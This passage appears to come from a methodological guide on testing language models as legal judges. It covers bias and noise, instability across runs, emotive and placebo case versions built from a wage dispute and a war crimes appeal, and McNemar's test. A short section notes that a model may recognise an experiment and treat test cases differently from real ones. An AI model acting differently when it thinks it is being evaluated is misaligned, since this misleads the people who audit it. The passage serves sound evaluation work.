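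Scoring liability first and the amount second is better. Suppose workers should win 80 of 100 claims, but the model wrongly dismisses 8 of these and wrongly grants 5 of the other 20. The evaluator reports that the model dismissed 10% of the good claims and allowed 25% of the bad ones. The evaluator then measures the error in the amount on the 72 claims where the model correctly found the employer liable. The five wrongful awards have no percentage error because the correct amount is zero, so the evaluator lists them in yuan.

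The method used for a panel's verdicts also works for repeated runs of one case. If seven runs award 60,000 yuan and three award nothing, the evaluator should report that the model found liability in 70% of runs and awarded an average of 60,000 yuan in those runs, rather than report an overall average of 42,000.

This method can favour a model that dismisses difficult claims, because only the easier ones remain when the evaluator scores the amounts. When comparing models, the evaluator should use only the claims for which every model decided liability correctly.

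### Separating bias from variation

The mean squared error combines a model's consistent error on a case with its run-to-run variation. As before, let R be the reference judgment and N the model's average decision in the neutral condition. For any single answer x,

x − R = (N − R) + (x − N).

Squaring both sides gives

(x − R)² = (N − R)² + (x − N)² + 2(N − R)(x − N).

The last term averages to zero over many runs, because N − R is the same every time and the answers above and below N cancel. This leaves

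mean squared error = (N − R)² + average of (x − N)²

or, in words,

mean squared error = squared bias + variance.

Here, bias is the baseline error on that case. In the example with five awards, the errors in thousands of yuan are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 11, and their mean square is 46. The bias is 6, and its square accounts for 36 of the 46. Variation around the average accounts for the other 10. Averaging many runs could remove the part due to variation, but the bias would remain.

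Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use this equation throughout *Noise* (2021), their book about unwanted variation in human judgments such as criminal sentences. They call the standard deviation of the judgments "noise", so mean squared error equals bias² + noise². They argue that organisations focus too much on bias and too little on noise, although reducing either reduces the total error. The equation assumes that an award 10,000 too high is as bad as one 10,000 too low, which a legal system may not accept, especially in criminal cases.

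A similar calculation separates the error shared by all cases from the errors specific to each. The average squared baseline error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Suppose model D's baseline errors in three disputes are +20,000, −20,000 and 0 yuan, while model E's are +18,000, +16,000 and +14,000. The square root of the mean squared error is about 16,000 yuan for both. D's errors average zero, so calibration can't reduce them. E's errors average +16,000, and subtracting this leaves +2,000, 0 and −2,000. The evaluator would have to check the correction on other disputes, because it was calculated from these three.

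*Noise* makes a related distinction between judges who are generally harsher than their colleagues ("level noise") and judges who react differently to particular cases ("pattern noise"). A harsh judge adds noise to a court because only some defendants appear before that judge. If one equally harsh model decided every case, all defendants would receive the same extra punishment, and the harshness would be bias rather than noise.

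### Why a few runs overstate bias

Let m be the average of n runs, which the evaluator uses as an estimate of N. Its error is

m − R = (N − R) + (m − N).

Squaring and averaging works as before, except that the variance is now that of m. If the runs are independent, this is the variance of a single run divided by n. Therefore

expected value of (m − R)² = squared bias + run variance / n.

Suppose a model has no bias on a case, but its awards vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10,000 yuan. An evaluator who averages four runs will typically find an apparent bias of about 5,000 yuan, and one who averages 25 will find about 2,000. With few runs, an unbiased but variable model can appear more biased than a steady model with a real bias of 4,000 yuan.

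To correct this, the evaluator estimates the run variance from the answers and subtracts 1/n of it. In the example with five awards, the squared deviations from the average add up to 50. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a run variance of 12.5, and a fifth of that is 2.5. The corrected squared bias is 36 − 2.5 = 33.5, or a bias of about 5,800 yuan instead of 6,000. The corrected figure can be negative for a single case. The evaluator should keep negative values when averaging over many cases, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high again.

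The average signed error needs no such correction, since chance raises it as often as it lowers it. But chance inflates the mean absolute error, because taking absolute values makes chance differences of either sign positive.

Feng and colleagues gave different labels to identical prompts, so any apparent effect of wording was due to chance. With two calls for each prompt and order of answers, the estimate for Qwen was 0.041 before correction and −0.005 after. In a separate comparison, Qwen3.6 appeared more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3 before the correction and less sensitive after it. Shifts between neutral and pressure conditions need a similar correction.

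### Different answers to identical legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured run-to-run variation on 500 appeals in which US federal judges had split two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They instructed it to change the names, present both sides with equal strength and not hint at the result.

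The researchers put each question to three models 20 times and asked which party should win. They set the temperature to 0 and made the other available settings as deterministic as possible. They counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the others.

| Model | Unstable questions | Share, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 | 10.6% ± 2.7 |
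| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 | 50.4% ± 4.4 |

They also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14 (28% ± 12). Its temperature was fixed at 1, so this result isn't directly comparable with the others.

A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the same arguments or interests. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, about twice as many as chance would predict. Most of the instability was therefore specific to individual models, so an evaluator can't assume that a case that is stable for one model will be stable for another.

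The share of questions that appear unstable depends on the number of runs. If a model gives its less common answer to a question 5% of the time, 20 runs will reveal the instability in 64% of tests, but two runs will do so in only about 10%. The flip rate, the probability that two runs give different verdicts, is better for comparing studies because it does not depend on the number of runs. For this model, it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%.

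The flip rates in the experiment must have been much lower than the shares in the table. When a question has two possible answers, the flip rate can't exceed 50%, so across all 500 questions it was at most about 25% even for Gemini. It was probably well below that, since many of the unstable questions for Gemini and GPT-4o had very few dissenting answers. The questions were also hard by design, so the results are weak evidence about routine disputes.

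The models agreed with the court's majority in only 46% to 54% of answers, but they agreed with each other in 70% to 79%. These are contested appeals, so agreement with the court is a poor measure of baseline error. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training may have led the models to similar answers. If the summaries did favour one side, the prompt was not neutral, though it was meant to be.

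It is unclear how the newest models would perform on these 500 questions. Suttle and Lillis reused five of them with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they varied the arguments between trials, so the arguments rather than chance could have caused a change of verdict.

Newer models have still given varying answers on other legal tasks. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) summarises a study that ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Consistency was 97% to 100% on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, 62% to 92% on simpler legal analysis, and 17% to 61% on complex analysis. The study counted answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so the verdicts alone would have been more consistent.

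Some models from 2026 are steadier. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each marked the same 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays three times at temperature 0. Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost exactly the same marks each time. The average standard deviation between repeated marks was 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro. However, marking essays differs from deciding cases, and three repetitions can miss occasional changes.

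*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models 30 questions about contracts, three times under each of four conditions. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 21 of the questions correctly all twelve times. The paper recommends counting such questions separately from those to which a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because both raise its consistency.

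## Writing the emotive and public versions of a case

If an evaluator adds angry comments to a neutral prompt and the award changes, the anger may not be the cause. The comments might mention a fact that a court can lawfully consider, or the model might react to any extra text. The evaluator has to write the versions of the case in a way that rules out these explanations.

### Checking that the law excludes the material

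The same detail can be an extra-legal factor for one question and a relevant fact for another. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave judges a war crimes appeal in which the defendant was either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful, nationalist Serb. They call these attributes strictly irrelevant to whether he committed a crime, but note that a court may consider them when setting the penalty.

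Similarly, a family's suffering after a robbery may justify a longer sentence, but it is not evidence of who committed the robbery. Harm to a victim is relevant to guilt only if the offence requires a certain degree of harm. An evaluator who asks for a verdict and a sentence in one prompt should therefore score them separately.

A practical test is to write down the exact question the model has to answer, then ask a lawyer whether a court that believed the added statement could lawfully answer differently because of it. If so, the statement doesn't belong in a pressure condition.

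The legal question has to be narrow for this test to work. In the war crimes appeal, the Serbian defendant had told the trial court that he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. A judge could treat this remark as evidence of his intentions if they were in dispute. But the parties had agreed on the facts, and the appeal concerned a single point of law, so a judge could not lawfully decide it based on the remark.

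The answer can also depend on who is deciding. *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski, 2015) notes that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards litigants, but it also cites an 1897 American decision that called tears "legitimate arguments before a jury". A model acting as a juror may therefore need a different test from one acting as a judge.

### Six versions of one wage dispute

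Suppose a worker claims 250 hours of unpaid overtime at 200 yuan an hour, so the correct award is 50,000 yuan. The evaluator could write these versions, with any added text in the same place each time:

| Version | What the evaluator adds or changes |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing |
| Pressure for the worker | "Heartbreakingly, she missed every one of her little girl's birthdays, slaving away while the greedy owner treated himself to a third car." |
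| Pressure for the employer | "Tragically, he gave up the home his children grew up in to save his workers' jobs, only for one of them to turn on him." |
| Placebo text | "The hearing took place in a room on the second floor, and the clerk numbered the exhibits in the order in which they arrived." |
| Flat wording | "The worker has one daughter and was at work on each of her birthdays. The owner bought a third car during this period." |
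| Legally relevant change | The time sheets show 200 hours of overtime instead of 250 |

The placebo text shows what happens when the file simply gets longer. The flat wording gives the model the same irrelevant facts as the worker's pressure version, without the emotional language. Write N for the average award in the neutral version, L for the placebo, F for the flat wording and P for the pressure version. The context shift then splits into three parts:

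P − N = (L − N) + (F − L) + (P − F)

or, in words,

context shift = effect of any added text + effect of the irrelevant facts + effect of the emotional wording.

If the average awards are 50,000, 51,000, 54,000 and 60,000 yuan, the context shift is 10,000 yuan. Of this, 1,000 comes from adding any text, 3,000 from the facts about the birthdays and the car, and 6,000 from the wording. A court that had a clerk rewrite every submission in plain language would remove only the 6,000 that comes from the wording. The same calculation for the employer's version requires a flatly worded copy of that version.

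Testing a model with pressure for each side shows whether it moves towards the side that the text favours. Suppose another model awards 50,000 yuan in the neutral version, 58,000 with pressure for the worker and 54,000 with pressure for the employer. The two awards under pressure average 56,000 yuan, so emotive text raises the award by 6,000 on average. Favouring the worker adds another 2,000, and favouring the employer subtracts 2,000. An evaluator who ran only the worker's version would attribute the whole 8,000 yuan increase to sympathy for the worker. This calculation assumes that the two texts are equally strong, which the evaluator can check by asking people to rate them.

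A model's decision can also shift against the side the text favours. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026), for example, defendants' statements to simulated jurors sometimes backfired.

The legally relevant change tests responsiveness. With 50 fewer hours of overtime, the award should fall by 10,000 yuan, so a model that lowers it by 2,000 yuan has made only a fifth of the required change. Of the six versions, only this one would expose a program that always awards 50,000 yuan.

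Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found a combination of this kind outside law. They asked 13 models to classify requests to chatbots as safe or unsafe. As a placebo, they shuffled explanatory notes so that requests came with notes about other requests, and the models' scores hardly changed. But the models also mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training when the researchers rewrote the definition of "unsafe". The researchers use "context-sensitivity" to mean a model's use of relevant explanations, so a high value can be a good result.

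Shuffling is an easy way to get realistic placebo text, but it needs care when a study tests the effect of pressure, because irrelevant comments about a different employer can still be angry.

### Separating emotion from the length of a conversation

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) used some of these controls in an experiment on personal advice. A user with weak prospects announces a risky plan, such as leaving a stable job to write full time, and asks the model to approve. The researchers presented the same facts in one message, in several unemotional messages, or in several messages expressing burnout, loneliness and desperation. They scored six models' encouragement from 0 to 100.

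The average score was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the unemotional conversation and 31.5 for the emotional one. Comparing the two conversations puts the effect of emotion at 12.9 points. Someone who compared the emotional conversation only with the single message would attribute 19.3 points to emotion, including the 6.4 that come with the longer conversation. That 6.4-point difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that length has no effect.

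The control is still incomplete because the emotional messages are longer and mention the user's burnout, which is arguably a good reason to consider leaving a job. A version that states the burnout flatly would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the emotion. Results from a wage dispute are easier to interpret because the law already establishes that the worker's exhaustion does not change the hourly rate.

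The models also differed in how much they encouraged the user in the unemotional conversation and how much emotion changed this. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48.3 in the unemotional conversation and rose by 19.8 points when emotion was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 25.0 and rose by 22.6. Claude Opus 4.8 started at 10.1 and showed no significant change.

In the first round, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared unaffected by emotion because some of GPT-5.5's answers were empty and some of Gemini's broke off early. After the researchers fixed the settings and collected the answers again, both models showed a clear effect. Evaluators should therefore check that the answers in every condition are complete before comparing them.

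### Sympathy and precedent in a war crimes appeal

The appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o in *Judge AI* tests both context sensitivity and responsiveness. Spamann and Klöhn wrote it for their 2016 experiment with US federal judges. A trial court has convicted the most senior officer of a national army of aiding and abetting war crimes by an allied armed group in Bosnia. He organised ammunition, fuel and salaries for the group and knew about its crimes. The judge must decide whether this is enough for a conviction, or whether the law also requires that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agree that his help was not specifically directed at them.

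The experiment pairs each of two defendants with each of two precedents, making four versions of the case. Ante Horvat is a Croat who expresses deep regret about the war and later joins a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković is a Serb who mocks the tribunal and later chairs the United Serbia Party. The *Vasiljević* precedent contains a sentence that supports the defence, while *Šainović* supports the conviction because it expressly rejects the "specific direction" requirement.

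The *Online Appendix* to Spamann and Klöhn's 2016 paper lists the judges' individual decisions. The number who upheld the conviction in each version was:

| Defendant | Precedent for the defence | Precedent for the prosecution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Total | 9 of 14 (64%) | 10 of 17 (59%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

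The "6 of 6" is an inference. It is the only count that fits both a total of 31 judges and the 45-percentage-point gap that Spamann and Klöhn report between the defendants.

Comparing the rows shows the effect of sympathy, and comparing the columns shows the effect of precedent. The judges were 5 percentage points less likely to uphold a conviction when the precedent supported it. This is the opposite of the effect precedent should have, but with so few judges it could easily be chance.

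The 45-point gap is less certain than it looks. The appendix marks three of the reversals as apparent slips, because the judges' written reasons support upholding the conviction. Two other judges, both with Horvat's case, were counted as reversing, although one wrote that there was too little time to form a judgment and the other gave no reasons. If the three slips are counted as affirmances and these two judges are excluded, 9 of 15 judges affirmed in Horvat's case and 13 of 14 in Vuković's, and the gap falls to about 33 points.

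GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, as did the 91 law students whom *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared with the judges. *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that GPT-4o followed the precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. The judges' decisions matched the precedent in 15 of 31 cases (48%), by the counts in the table.

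Mousicos also writes that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time. The experiment can't show this, because each judge saw only one defendant and nobody knows what that judge would have decided with the other. The experiment can only compare groups of judges. An evaluator can avoid this problem with a language model by giving it all four versions many times in separate conversations.

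### Why the experiment needs two precedents

Suppose the experiment had varied only the defendant and used only the precedent for the prosecution. A program that always upheld convictions without reading the file would have a sympathy effect of zero. So would a model that carefully read and applied the precedent, since it would also uphold every conviction. With the precedent for the defence, the program would still uphold every conviction, while the model would uphold none.

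In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) argue that measuring how nonlegal factors influence human judges does not show how much the law matters, because much of the variation in judges' decisions remains unexplained and could be due to either.

However, following the precedent was not necessarily correct. Spamann told the law professors in his survey that there was no strong precedent on the point. The helpful sentence in *Vasiljević* was arguably a dictum, a remark that the earlier court did not need to make to decide its case and that therefore doesn't bind later courts. Six of the 14 judges who received this precedent discussed it, declined to follow it and upheld the conviction. They may have applied the law more carefully than a model that followed the sentence every time.

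It is therefore better to test responsiveness by changing something that settles the result, such as a binding statute or the number of hours worked. A weak precedent can then be used to test whether the model gives weak authority less weight than strong authority.

### The attempts to make GPT-4o decide like the judges

Posner and Saran failed to make GPT-4o decide like the judges, even when they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or told it explicitly to consider sympathy. According to Mousicos, they also introduced it to legal realism, the theory that factors outside the law influence judges' rulings, and encouraged it to think about justice more broadly. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, reports that even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them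 as legally irrelevant.

GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts in at least some of these answers, so overlooking a paragraph about a defendant's remorse in a long file can't fully explain the missing sympathy effect. But the summary goes too far in suggesting that the model's formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture". The failure of a few prompts on one case with one model can't show this, and Katz and Zamir later found that other prompts did make models, including GPT-4o, disregard legal rules in favour of justice.

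Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students. Norton and Rapoport, in *Cyber-U*, quote them as saying that anyone who rejects this conclusion must think that students are better judges. But students could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's nationality and manner when the only question is what a legal rule means. Klerman and Spamann also found no evidence that sympathy swayed judges in their car accident case.

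The judges and the model also worked from different materials. The judges had 50 minutes with the full trial judgment, statute and precedent. According to Norton and Rapoport, GPT-4o received the facts and briefs, with summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. A shorter file could make the precedent more prominent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a model decide the case instead of a person.

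### Changing only one thing

The two defendants in the war crimes appeal differ in much more than remorse. The appendix shows that the evaluator who switches from Horvat to Vuković also changes:

- the defendant's nationality and his career after the war
- the army, the armed group and the towns where the crimes took place (Mostar becomes Sarajevo)
- the political leader he advised (Franjo Tudjman becomes Slobodan Milošević)
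- how he learned of the crimes (NATO briefings become diplomatic reports)
- which side's brief ends with an emotional paragraph.

Spamann and Klöhn needed most of these changes to make each story historically plausible. The changes can be used together to test whether irrelevant attributes influence judges, but not to identify which attribute did. If a model treated Vuković more harshly, the cause might be his lack of remorse, his nationality, or what the model had learned about Milošević and the siege of Sarajevo. To test remorse alone, the evaluator would keep Horvat and delete only the paragraph in which he expresses regret.

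Accidental differences are harder to notice. In the version with the prosecution's precedent, the prosecution's brief states that *Šainović* "expressly required" specific direction, but "required" should be "rejected". The judges' reasons suggest that this misled none of them. It could still affect a model, and it occurs in only one of the two precedent conditions. A word-by-word comparison of the versions would catch such errors.

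Hu and colleagues keep such differences small by taking a real judgment and altering only the sentences that state a characteristic such as the defendant's gender. They submit each version as a separate query so that the model can't compare them and infer what is being tested. The evaluator still has to check the rest of the judgment, because a changed gender in one sentence may contradict a pronoun or a medical detail in another.

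An evaluator can change one thing at a time and still study two things together. The four versions of the appeal cover every combination of defendant and precedent, so each comparison can hold the other factor constant. The evaluator can also check whether sympathy matters more when the law is favourable. For the judges, the gap between defendants was 25 points with the defence's precedent (75% versus 50%) and 64 points with the prosecution's (100% versus 36%). With only 6 to 11 judges per version, the difference between these gaps is weak evidence.

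### Close cases and stronger pressure

A case with an obvious answer can make a sensitive model look steady. Suppose a model's probability of finding for the worker is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a score, and pressure to favor the employer lowers s by 1. In a balanced case, s is 0, and the probability falls from 50% to 27%. In a very strong case, s is 5, and the same pressure lowers the probability from 99.3% to 98.2%. The evaluator would need thousands of runs to detect the drop in the strong case.

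Some evidence suggests that models behave this way. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* cites an experiment by Temkit (2026) in which the positive or negative tone of earlier turns in a conversation shifted 12 models' later judgments, mostly on items the models were uncertain about. Alloula and colleagues likewise found that models learned from added explanations when their prior beliefs were weak.

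GPT-4o's result in the war crimes appeal is hard to interpret because the precedent may have left little room for sympathy to affect the decision. Mousicos notes that the case was meant to be ambiguous, but if the model followed the precedent more than 90% of the time, each precedent made its decision nearly certain. A version with no precedent on the point would be a more sensitive test. GPT-5's perfect score in the choice-of-law experiment has the same limitation.

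An evaluator can use neutral runs to select suitable cases, such as those in which the model rules for each side between 20% and 80% of the time. Lawyers' opinions are not enough, because a case that divides lawyers may be easy for the model. The test should still include some clear cases, since a court will see many of them and a flipped decision in a clear case is a more serious failure.

The evaluator should also vary the strength of the pressure. If a mild complaint has no effect, the evaluator doesn't know whether the model would resist a furious one. Spamann and colleagues had this problem when they tested whether precedent influences judges. They expected the *Vasiljević* precedent to be strong enough to influence US judges. When it wasn't, they added a much stronger precedent, based on a decision with the same facts, in the other six countries. Across 299 judges, they could still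 barely detect an effect of precedent. Because they had tried the stronger precedent, a weak test could no longer fully explain the result.

Using three levels of pressure also lets an evaluator see how the response changes as pressure increases. Suppose the average award rises from 50,000 yuan to 52,000 under mild pressure and 57,000 under moderate pressure, then returns to 50,000 under extreme pressure. The model may discount obviously manipulative material while still reacting to subtler appeals. A test that used only the extreme version would have found no effect. The texts should be the same length at every level so that the evaluator doesn't mistake an effect of length for an effect of pressure.

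### Emotion in the file and public opinion outside it

Some emotive material is part of the case file. A brief may describe the defendant's regret, a witness may cry, or a victim may seem unusually virtuous. The virtuous victim is one of the portrayals that *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* varies. Public material comes from outside the proceedings and includes online comments, newspaper coverage and the knowledge that a trial is being broadcast.

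The emotive and public versions need separate tests because a court can deal with the two kinds of material differently. It can keep newspaper articles and online comments away from the model, but it can't delete a defendant's statement, which may contain an alibi as well as an appeal for mercy. The model has to use the relevant part of the statement and disregard the rest. A small context shift from online comments therefore doesn't show that a model can handle an emotional witness statement.

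Public comments also tend to combine several influences. A comment such as "He cheated my cousin too, and everyone knows the law is on her side" contains an allegation, a legal opinion and a claim about what most people think. The evaluator should remove the allegation and the legal opinion, because the model may respond to the first as evidence and to the second as an advocate's argument. To test the effect of majority opinion alone, the evaluator could state in neutral wording that 80% of commenters support the worker, and compare this with a version in which 80% support the employer. The prompt Xie and colleagues used for Chinese labour disputes described social media reactions, so the same questions arise there.

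Mentioning that two million people are watching a broadcast of the hearing adds pressure without favouring either side, so the evaluator has no reason to expect a higher or lower award. If the broadcast raises some awards and lowers others, the average shift could be close to zero, so the evaluator should also look at the size of the shift in each case. A suitable placebo would be a statement that the court is recording the hearing for its archive, which is similar in length and subject but involves no audience.

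### When a model recognises the test

A model may treat a case differently if the prompt resembles an experiment. Spamann and Klöhn told the judges that they were studying legal reasoning, but not that the defendant varied. They published their results in 2016, eight years before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model could have learned from the paper that the defendant's character was legally irrelevant and that the researchers were testing whether it influenced the judges. The appendix, which anyone can download, marks the differences between the versions in brackets.

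If a model recognizes that material was added deliberately, this could bias the result in either direction. A model that identifies the sympathetic paragraph as a trap may ignore it in the experiment but respond to similar material in a real case file. But if a short prompt contains five facts and a page of angry comments, the model may infer that the user wants the comments to count, because there is no other obvious reason to include them.

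Changing the names in a published case does little to stop a model from recognizing it if the legal problem and structure stay the same. The evaluator can instead write a new dispute that tests the same kind of sympathy and run it alongside the published one. If the model ignores sympathy in the published case but responds to it in the new one, a plausible explanation is that it remembered or recognized the published case. The difference could also arise because one case is more evenly balanced than the other, so the evaluator should first match the two cases on how often the model finds for each side in the neutral versions.

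The pressure should also appear where it would in practice. A tearful passage is less conspicuous in a ten-page witness statement than under the heading "Emotional information" in a short prompt. Before the main test, the evaluator can ask several models, in separate conversations, which passages look artificial, and rewrite those. If some of a model's answers in the main test mention an experiment, the evaluator can compare the context shift with and without those answers. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so even if no answer mentions an experiment, the model may not have taken the case as real.

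## Calculating how far context moves the decisions

An evaluator runs both versions of each case several times. The context shift for a case is the average decision under pressure minus the average neutral decision. The table below gives made-up results, in thousands of yuan, for five wage disputes. The text added in the pressure condition favours the worker.

| Dispute | Reference judgment | Neutral award | Award under pressure | Baseline error | Context shift |
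|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 48 | −10 | +8 |
| 2 | 80 | 76 | 80 | −4 | +4 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 60 | 62 | 61 | +2 | −1 |
| 5 | 40 | 42 | 42 | +2 | 0 |

The mean signed shift is +2,000 yuan, so pressure raises what the five employers pay by 10,000 yuan in total. The mean absolute shift, which ignores direction, is 2,800 yuan. The root mean square shift (the square root of the average squared shift) is higher, at about 4,000 yuan, because squaring gives more weight to large shifts.

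A court may care most about how often context shifts an award by a large amount. If a large shift means more than 10% of the neutral award, only dispute 1 counts, and the share of large shifts is 20%. With a 5% threshold, dispute 2 would also count and the share would be 40%, so the evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing the results. Percentages also make shifts comparable when claims differ greatly in size, and Xie and colleagues used ratio measures for their labour awards.

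### Whether pressure worsens or hides the baseline error

Write b for the baseline error on a case and s for its context shift. A single answer under pressure then differs from the reference judgment by b + s, plus a chance deviation that averages to zero over many runs. Squaring this and averaging over runs gives (b + s)² plus the run variance under pressure. Expanding the square and averaging over cases gives

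mean squared error under pressure = mean of b² + mean of s² + 2 × mean of (b × s) + mean run variance.

The first term is the squared bias that the neutral runs already measure. The third, the cross term, is negative when pressure mostly pushes awards back towards the reference judgment and positive when it mostly pushes them further away.

Across the five disputes, with amounts in thousands of yuan, b² averages 24.8 and s² averages 16.4. The products of b and s are −80, −16, 0, −2 and 0, which average −19.6. Without run variance, the mean squared error under pressure is 24.8 + 16.4 − (2 × 19.6) = 2.0. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) falls from about 5,000 yuan in the neutral condition to 1,400 under pressure, because the shift under pressure offsets most of the model's baseline error.

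If text favouring the employer causes equal shifts in the opposite direction, the cross term becomes +39.2, the mean squared error rises to 80.4, and the typical error is about 9,000 yuan. The model is equally sensitive to both texts, but an evaluator who tested only the text favouring the worker and compared only the size of the errors would conclude that public pressure makes the model more accurate.

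The cross term can't be calculated by multiplying the average baseline error by the average shift, and it can be large even when both averages are zero. Here the averages are −2 and +2, so their product is −4, about a fifth of the actual cross term of −19.6. The rest arises because the model moves most in the disputes where its neutral award is furthest from correct.

### Removing run-to-run variation from the shift

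An evaluator calculates each shift from two averages, and both contain some run-to-run variation. If the runs are independent,

expected squared shift = s² + neutral run variance / neutral runs + pressure run variance / pressure runs.

If the added text has no effect on a model's awards, but the awards vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10,000 yuan, five runs in each condition will typically produce an apparent shift of about 6,300 yuan. The evaluator corrects the mean squared shift by subtracting the last two terms, as with squared bias in the neutral condition.

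Unlike the signed mean, the share of large moves needs a correction for chance error, and no simple formula provides it. If the awards in this example are around 50,000 yuan and the chance errors follow a bell curve, about 43% of cases will appear to move by more than 10% by chance alone. To estimate this share, the evaluator can run the neutral version ten times and count the cases that show a large move between the first five runs and the last five. This works only if answers vary about as much under pressure as they do in the neutral condition.

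Chance also makes the cross term too low on average. Calculating the baseline error b adds the neutral average, while calculating the shift s subtracts it, so a chance error in that average moves b and s in opposite directions. This lowers their average product by the variance of the neutral runs divided by the number of neutral runs. As a result, a model with no bias and no sensitivity would seem to have errors that pressure corrects. Using half of the neutral runs to calculate b and the other half to calculate s removes this distortion.

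Running each case more times can be a better use of resources than adding cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many general benchmarks and found that variation between answers to the same question usually exceeded variation from the choice of questions. Suppose the true shifts in 100 wage disputes have a standard deviation of 4,000 yuan, and repeated awards in the same dispute again have a standard deviation of 10,000 yuan. The mean shift then has a standard error of about 1,500 yuan with one run per condition, 750 with five and 510 with twenty. More runs can't bring it below 400 yuan, because the remaining error comes from the choice of disputes.

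Missing answers can bias the measured shift no matter how many runs there are. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* averaged ten valid answers to each prompt, discarding refusals and answers without a number, and allowed up to 30 attempts to get the ten. If a model refuses more often when the file contains emotive material, the shift reflects only the runs in which it answered. The evaluator should therefore report the refusal rate in each condition.

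### Verdicts in 200 cases

Suppose a model decides 200 cases once in each condition, with these results:

| | Right under pressure | Wrong under pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the neutral condition | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Wrong in the neutral condition | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, but 38 verdicts flip, which is 19% of the cases. The fall in accuracy is smaller because 14 of the flips correct earlier mistakes, which offsets 14 of the 24 flips that introduce new ones.

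McNemar's test checks whether the fall in accuracy could be due to chance. It leaves out the 162 cases that stayed right or stayed wrong. If pressure has no effect, each of the 38 flips is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test takes the probability of getting 14 or fewer heads in 38 tosses, which is 7.2%, and doubles it to allow for a change in either direction. This gives p = 0.14, so the fall is not statistically significant.

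Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact test's false-positive rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, although the nominal rate was 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which never exceeded the nominal rate in their 9,595 scenarios. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which here gives 0.143 − 0.035, or about 0.11.

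The test is valid even with one run per condition, as *Instability Floors* (2026) explains for fairness audits of medical AI. If a model decides a case correctly with probability p in both conditions, the chance of "right, then wrong" is p(1 − p), the same as the chance of "wrong, then right". Run-to-run variation therefore adds flips equally in both directions, which makes a real effect harder to detect but doesn't create a false one.

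However, as in the choice-of-law experiment, gains and losses in accuracy can hide a consistent shift towards one side. Suppose the added text favours the worker, and the evaluator sorts the same 38 flips by who benefits. Of the 24 verdicts that became wrong, 22 moved to the worker, as did 12 of the 14 that became right. With 34 flips towards the worker and 4 towards the employer, the exact test gives a p-value below one in a million. The added text clearly moved the verdicts, although the evidence that it reduced accuracy is weak.

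### How many cases a test needs

Before running the experiment, an evaluator can estimate how many cases McNemar's test will need. The usual large-sample formula, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) credits to Connor (1987), depends on the share of verdicts that flip, D, and the net change, d:

number of cases = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² / d².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d. With D = 0.19 and d = 0.05, the formula gives 594, so an evaluator needs about 600 cases to detect a fall in accuracy of 5 percentage points, and the 200 in the example were too few. About 65 cases would be enough to detect the net movement of 15 points towards the worker.

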